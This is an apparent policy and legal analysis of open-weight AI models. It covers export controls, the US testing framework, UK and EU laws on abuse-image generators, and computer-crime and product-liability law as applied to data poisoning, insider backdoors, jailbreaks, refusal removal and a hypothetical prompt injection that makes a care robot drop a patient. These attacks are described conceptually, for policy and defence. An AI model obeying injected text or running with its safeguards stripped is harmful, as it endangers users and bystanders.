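Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems in July is the best example of a defender who needed open weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Some were in the Linux kernel.

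Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview made several times as many discoveries while Anthropic kept the model's weights private, so public weights may not have been necessary. The two counts can't be compared closely, but they suggest that defenders benefit mainly from access to a capable model, which a developer can give them without also giving it to attackers. Open weights help most when defenders must keep data on their own computers, can't get on a company's approved list, or have had requests blocked by its filters.

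Attackers also benefit. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the company Dream reported an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so this is only weak evidence about open weights.

In software, the balance between attackers and defenders depends largely on how quickly people install fixes. Amodei expects biology to be much worse for defenders, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He presents this as a worry to test before release, and there is no public case to test it on. Still, it is a good reason to doubt the letter's comparison with open-source software, because no one can protect a vulnerable population overnight the way they can patch a computer.

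Tse and colleagues hold that whether releasing a model's weights is acceptable depends partly on society's resilience, including its security infrastructure and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Weights that are too dangerous to publish now might therefore become acceptable to release once defences improve.

### Restriction across borders

The clearest test came in June, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai, a company on a US blacklist, began rolling out GLM-5.2 the next day. Willison's (2026) *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* records that paying subscribers got the model on 13 June, and that everyone else could download its weights from 16 June under a licence with very few conditions. Within a week, GLM-5.2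 led the rankings of open models.

Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so the order can't have caused the release. The timing shows that a government can block one company's model while other capable models remain available. But GLM-5.2 was not a full replacement for Fable 5, since its hacking ability was months behind the best closed models. A national restriction can therefore delay access to the most advanced abilities, even if it can't prevent access for long, and the delay may be useful if defenders take advantage of it.

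Opponents of restriction also expect it to push people toward other countries' models. Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. This has partly happened already, without any ban. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. He wants the US government to make safer American ones a national priority.

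Gomes argues more broadly that restricting an activity without offering a supervised alternative moves it from places where somebody can audit it to places where nobody can. His best evidence is a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025, and which US prosecutors broke up. He also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that employees get around office rules, but it is weak evidence about what countries or criminals would do under a ban on publishing weights.

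Export controls on chips still have some effect when chips are smuggled, because smuggled chips cost more and arrive later. Officials can also seize each smuggled chip, whereas one person who gets a model's weights can copy them for the whole world. Khawam (2026) therefore argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, and that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

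Amodei prefers to restrict access to chips, arguing that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American hardware. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. If so, a developer can get within months of the leading models without Nvidia's chips. This doesn't refute Amodei's claim, which is about overtaking the United States, but a model a few months behind may be dangerous enough in the hands of criminals.

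### The US voluntary framework

President Trump signed an executive order on 3 June that called for a system to test advanced models before release. The resulting framework is voluntary, and officials described it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it, and logs their access.

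The framework exempts open models and provides that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. The government therefore reviews only models that a provider could still repair or withdraw. Judged by risk alone, open models should take priority for review, because nobody can repair or withdraw them after release.

The practical explanation is that a voluntary scheme depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But that doesn't explain why American open models are exempt, since their developers could take part as easily as anyone else. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. Outsiders couldn't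 judge the details because the White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

An article in Tech Policy Press argued that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Amodei similarly calls for testing all capable models. He accepts that the testing would have to be global and would need China's agreement, which he thinks is possible for biological weapons because China would also be at risk. In the United States, compulsory licences could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

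### Between a ban and free release

Most of the practical proposals try to keep some of the benefits of openness while limiting who gets a model, or when.

| Proposal | Who gets the model | What still works once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Selected testers first, then everyone | Any fixes that defenders made in the meantime |
| Capability thresholds | Everyone, if the model is below the limit | Nothing, if the developer misjudged it |
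| Vetted access | Approved users only | Nothing, if one of them leaks a copy |
| Duties on hosts | Anyone the host accepts | Checks by the hosts that comply |

GLM-5.3 is the main example of staged release. Z.ai first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then opened it to more users through its hosted service, and published the weights after two weeks. It also offered open-source maintainers scans of their projects. The company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield," but acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights.

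A two-week delay is long enough to find flaws but often too short for users to install the fixes. Anthropic had given some defenders a much longer head start by providing Mythos Preview four months earlier. The delay also had no lasting effect on misuse, since modified copies without refusals appeared within days. It does show that a Chinese developer will hold back a model over security concerns, which makes an international agreement on testing a little more plausible.

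The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai helped to write, presents this release as an example for others. It sorts models into three zones. A green model can go straight to open release, a yellow one needs restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unpublished. A model is green only if its risk remains acceptable even after someone has removed its refusals or trained it to do harm. A staged release that ends with public weights ought to meet this demanding standard too, because the last stage removes the restrictions that made a yellow model tolerable.

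The framework sets its thresholds by weighing four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society can absorb. Releasing the weights makes the first two riskier, so an open model should count as too dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. The framework has no separate test for each factor and allows different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. A company eager to release its model could probably find grounds to place it in the green zone, so an outside evaluator would make the threshold more credible.

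The simplest thresholds are based on the computing power used in training, which is easier to check than a model's abilities. Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications fall below such thresholds, because removing a model's refusals takes so little computing power. Small models that run on ordinary computers may also fall below them.

Vetted access suits researchers and auditors, who can study the weights without a public release. It does less for the startups, students and poorer countries that openness is meant to help, since they are the least likely to pass a vetting process. A possible compromise is to confine dangerous abilities to a separate module during pretraining, then publish the model without that module. Amodei mentions work on this by Anthropic and AE Studio, but researchers have so far shown it only at small scale.

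Hosts could check who downloads or rents a model, watch for abuse and remove dangerous versions. Tse and colleagues see hosts as one of the main remaining points of control after a developer releases a model's weights. Hosts can control the largest models more easily because most people who want to run one have to rent hardware. GLM-5.2, for example, has 753 billion weights, which fill about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up nearly 380 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory.

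These checks are weaker for small models, and for anyone who rents from a company abroad. People who upload modified versions of a model also don't reliably carry over its labels and restrictions on use. A duty tied to what a model can do would address the risk better than making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That idea, raised in the US debate, would treat a harmless translation model and a capable hacking model alike.

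Gomes would go further and build the checks into the chips. A processor could produce a verifiable record of the training or use it is running, and limit large jobs that have no such record. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could oversee the system. This would allow open weights to circulate while making large-scale misuse harder to hide. He concedes that older chips lack these functions, that verification on this scale is unproven, and that monitoring computers raises civil-liberties problems. China would also have to build the checks into Huawei's chips.

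## Criminal law, developers' duties and liability

Neither the United States nor the European Union bans publishing model weights as such, and the US framework for testing new models is voluntary. The binding laws apply to the person who corrupts a system, the supplier of a tool for doing so, the original developer, the website that hosts the result, or the operator who uses the system, but few apply to all of them.

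### Tools made for sexual abuse

The most specific criminal laws concern image generators. In the UK it was already a crime to make or possess AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but not to own a model fine-tuned to produce them. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet mentions an anonymous web page with links to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims.

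Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes this gap by criminalising making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a "thing" for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence should cover a file of model weights and a website that generates images for customers.

The offence in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is not yet in force, as far as the public record shows. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police. Under the Act's commencement rules, section 72 comes into force only when ministers make regulations for it. In late August the official text still marked the section as "prospective".

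Once the offence takes effect, it will apply to anyone who retrains the model, passes it on or keeps it. Company directors who consent to the offence also commit it. A host is not liable if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly on finding out.

According to the factsheet, the offence won't criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. The wording mostly supports this, because a general image generator isn't "made or adapted for use" in abuse merely because it could produce such images. The wording is harder to apply to someone who removes every safeguard from an image model and publishes it as uncensored. Doing so makes abuse images easier to produce, but a prosecutor would probably have to show that the person adapted the model for that use.

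Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, deals with tools for making fake intimate images of people. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker was making, adapting or supplying the tool for that use, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the maker intended. The maker has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without the consent of the person shown. The maximum sentence is three years. Possessing such a tool is not an offence under this section, though creating the images without consent is a separate crime. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) notes that both generator offences apply to companies as well as individuals.

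The EU's equivalent is a ban in the AI Act, its main law on AI. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). It covers "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

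The AI Act distinguishes a provider, who puts a system on the market, from a deployer, who uses it professionally. The amending law that added the ban, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), treats them differently. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden images, including by getting around its safeguards. A provider breaks it in either of two cases:

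- the system is intended to make the images; or
- people can foreseeably and repeatedly make them "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

The second case comes close to making refusal training and filters a legal duty for image generators. How far it extends to open-weight models depends on what counts as a significant modification. Retraining a model on thousands of pictures probably counts, but a regulator could reasonably decide that attaching a small file of additional weights published by someone else doesn't, since it takes only a few clicks. Under the amending law, providers are also expected to respond to reported misuse, but only with measures that are reasonable given how they released the system, and open-source releases are named as an example. Draft guidelines on the ban are open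 for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*.

The ban has two gaps. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the ban does not cover someone who makes such pictures of a former partner at home, though national criminal law may. The Act also treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when something else is added, such as a user interface, so a person who uploads only a file of weights may not have put a "system" on the market.

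### Laws written for break-ins

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, dates from 1986, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act from 1990. Most of their offences depend on whether someone had permission to use a computer or change what is on it. Many ways of corrupting an AI system require no break-in, so the laws apply much more clearly to some methods than to others.

| What the person does | How well these laws fit |
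|---|---|
| Uses a stolen account to alter a model's weights | Well: this is unauthorised access |
| Plants a backdoor as an employee with access to the training data | Partly: the access was authorised, but the damage was not |
| Publishes poisoned text for a developer to collect | Uncertain |
| Hides instructions in an email so that someone's agent deletes files | Fairly well: the sender causes unauthorised damage |
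| Jailbreaks a hosted model from their own account | Poorly: this is usually a breach of the provider's terms |
| Removes the refusals from their own downloaded copy | Not at all |

Poisoned text is difficult for the criminal law because the developer collects it, rather than the attacker sending it. A British case about email suggests how a court might reason. A teenager who had sent a former employer about five million emails argued that a company with an email address agrees to receive email. In 2006 the High Court held that this consent didn't extend to messages sent to disrupt the company's systems. By the same reasoning, a developer that collects web pages consents to the ordinary errors in them but not to text written to sabotage its model.

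The argument is weaker against an artist who uses Nightshade to alter pictures on her own website, because she never invited the developer to take them and may have expressly forbidden it. There appears to be no reported prosecution for poisoning training data, so nobody knows which cases the courts would treat as criminal.

Insiders and jailbreakers benefit from a narrow reading of the US computer-crime law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. An employee allowed to edit training data could make the same argument. But the law separately forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, and planting a backdoor arguably counts as damage because the definition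 includes harming the integrity of data or a program.

The employer can also sue. ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training, then sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

The UK's Computer Misuse Act also makes it a crime to supply a program or data while believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer offence. A model's weights are data, so this could apply to a person who advertises a modified model to criminals. It is much less likely to apply to someone who offers the same file to security testers, who break into systems with permission. The uploaders who advertise models for "offensive hacking" are somewhere between the two.

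### Resisting poisoning under the EU AI Act

Criminal law mostly applies after an attack, while the AI Act requires companies to prepare for one. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of their training data or of the pretrained models they build on, and to inputs designed to cause mistakes. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or serve as safety components in products such as medical devices, but a general chatbot isn't high-risk by default.

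Providers can't guarantee that a system is immune to attack, because no scan can prove that a model has no backdoor, and the article doesn't require them to. They will probably comply by recording where their data and models came from, testing for known attacks and restricting who can change the system. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" describes outsiders better than employees with permission to edit the data, so a provider could satisfy much of the article and still have little protection against an insider.

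The EU's rules for high-risk AI don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The starting date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit before the rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption could discourage a manufacturer from replacing a model that turns out to be easy to attack, if the replacement counts as a significant change.

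The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU if they sell there or if people in the EU use their systems' output (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*). It is harder to enforce against an anonymous uploader abroad.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company takes over a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A recruitment firm that fine-tunes a general chatbot to rank applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to show that its version resists poisoning.

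The original provider then stops being responsible for that version under the AI Act. It must still supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give the new provider reasonable access for testing. The 2026 amendment added fines for refusing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified, for instance in a line of the licence, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

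Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess serious risks and protect the weights against theft and tampering. The EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

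Hardly anyone who removes a model's refusals will come near that limit. Anthropic used about 2,200 processor-hours to strip GLM-5.3. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is

2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 10²⁵, more than a thousand times as much. The rule is a sensible way to decide who should document a heavily retrained model, but it is a poor measure of danger.

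### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed similar laws on the most advanced AI models, aimed mainly at large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the law protects employees who report serious risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

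The audits are the most useful addition for dealing with insiders. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by anyone inside or outside the company. The public there mostly has to trust the developer's account, whereas an auditor can check it.

The laws do much less about what happens after release. Someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals does far less training than these laws cover. The 8 × 10²¹ operations that Anthropic used are less than a ten-thousandth of California's threshold. The laws don't require that person, or the website that hosts the modified copy, to have a framework, file reports or undergo audits. A developer can consider later tampering in its own risk assessment, and a careful one would. But the laws set no minimum for tamper resistance and don't require a developer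 to test its model with the safeguards removed.

Another California law partly fills the gap in civil cases. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to find whoever modified the system and prove the rest of the case.

### A care robot and a note on the wall

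Suppose that in 2027 a care home in the EU buys a new robot that helps patients stand up. A visitor tapes a printed note to the wall. The robot's camera picks up the text, its language model treats it as an instruction, and the robot lets go of a patient, who falls and breaks her hip.

**The stranger** is the easiest to blame. Using a robot to injure someone is still injuring them, so the stranger could be prosecuted for causing bodily harm and sued for damages. But the police may never identify the stranger, who may also have no money. A prosecutor would also have to deal with the defence that the note was a joke.

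**The operator** is the care home, which the patient could sue under national law for carelessness or for breaking its contract with her. Her case would depend largely on whether the home had ignored the manufacturer's warnings, skipped updates, or left the robot unsupervised where visitors could reach it. If it had done everything a competent care home would do, she might lose. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made carelessness involving AI easier to prove.

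**The manufacturer** is the most promising defendant, because of the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

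A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, helps to define this for robots. One rule requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and to have the machine record any interference. That rule would clearly apply if the visitor had replaced the robot's weights. It fits the note less well, because the note only gave the robot something to read and changed none of its software. A better fit is the rule that control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. Researchers have shown that written signs can hijack robots, so the manufacturer would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

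If the patient shows that the robot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Under the directive, the contribution of a third party such as the visitor doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product, though the manufacturer may try to recover the compensation from the visitor afterwards.

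Its best defence is probably that the robot was as safe as anyone could expect, because no known method stops every prompt injection. This defence would be more convincing if the robot had independent physical limits, such as a grip that can't open while bearing a person's weight. Without them, the patient can argue that the defect was letting a language model make that decision at all.

**The model's developer** may be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. It would argue that it sold a general model and warned customers about prompt injection, and that the fault lay in the robot's design. The directive lets component makers use that last defence. If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either.

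The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who published an open-weight model would owe the patient nothing. The robot's manufacturer would still be liable for building the model in. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid services. Another business that substantially modified the finished robot and then resold it would count as the manufacturer.

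Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. A robot sold in 2027 would therefore have to meet the general rules on machinery but not the specific ones on data and model poisoning. The AI Act would apply to a robot sold as a medical device, but the relevant duties do not start until 2 August 2028.

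### Protection for people who test in good faith

Researchers test whether an attack works by trying it, for example by taping up a sign in a laboratory to mislead a robot, and the law treats them unevenly. The UK Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act without a defence for good-faith research. The US Justice Department has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. The policy is also a poor fit for much AI testing, since a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may have no security flaw in the usual sense.

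Researchers who test hosted models also risk losing their accounts, because providers' terms usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is a small concession for a company and may matter more in practice, since a suspension can end a project immediately.

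A safe harbour needs conditions to keep criminals from claiming it too. Reasonable conditions would include attacking only test accounts and machines, reporting serious findings promptly, and not keeping other people's data. California's whistleblower protection is no substitute, because it covers certain employees but not outsiders.

Testing whether AI will generate child abuse images needs stricter control, because the test itself can produce illegal material. The EU's ban allows legitimate red-teaming where national law permits it. In the UK, ministers can authorise organisations to possess AI image generators made for this purpose, for reasons such as testing the generators' capabilities. An independent researcher without authorisation has no general research defence to the new offence. This is probably the right balance, though it means developers and approved bodies will do nearly all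 of this testing.

### Publishing research on attacks

In software security, a researcher usually tells the vendor about a flaw, allows time for a fix (often 90 days) and then publishes. This suits a jailbreak of a hosted model, but the wait doesn't help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Researchers differ in how much detail they publish. Lermen and colleagues withheld their exact method, while Arditi and colleagues explained how refusal works in enough detail for others to build on. Abliterated models, which have had their refusal behavior removed, have since multiplied, mainly because people wrote tools that made the technique easy to use. This suggests that releasing a finished tool calls for more caution than publishing a finding.

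Several defences against tampering looked strong until independent researchers attacked them. Withholding tools slows such checks, because every team has to rebuild the attack from a vague description. Sharing code with vetted researchers is a reasonable compromise, although it favours people at well-known institutions. For a finding that no one can fix, such as a cheaper way to remove a released model's safeguards, a paper can report the cost and success rate, which policymakers need, and leave out the method.

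The UK Act extends an existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover guidance on making AI-generated child abuse images.

### Proving what someone meant

Many crimes require proof of intent, or at least of knowledge or recklessness, and a corrupted model is poor evidence of any of them. An engineer who adds insecure code to a training set may be a saboteur or may not have checked it. If a model misbehaves only on certain subjects, someone may have planted a backdoor, or a few bad examples may have been included by accident among many good ones. Even the Pravda network's operators could claim that they were writing for human readers and not trying to influence AI models.

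Lawmakers can avoid the question by judging conduct instead. Section 99 of the UK Act uses a reasonable-person test, and product liability does not depend on fault. This approach has a greater drawback in criminal law, where a court applying an objective test can convict a careless hobbyist as well as a pornographer. Such a test is therefore easier to justify for a tool with one obvious purpose than for a general model without refusals.

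Intent is hardest to prove, and sometimes irrelevant, when the person in charge gives the order. A chief executive who has staff slant a chatbot's answers is using the company's own computers with its permission, which rules out most computer-misuse offences. If the chatbot cheats customers, fraud and consumer law may apply. The AI Act also bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, even if the distortion was unintended. The ban probably wouldn't cover a slight political bias.

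When intent matters, records are often the best evidence of it. A log showing that an employee tested a trigger phrase before adding the examples would be strong evidence that the employee acted deliberately. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software they upload, for five years after each upload. A person who retrains a downloaded model at home has no such duty, and investigators can usually learn what that person did only by seizing the computer.
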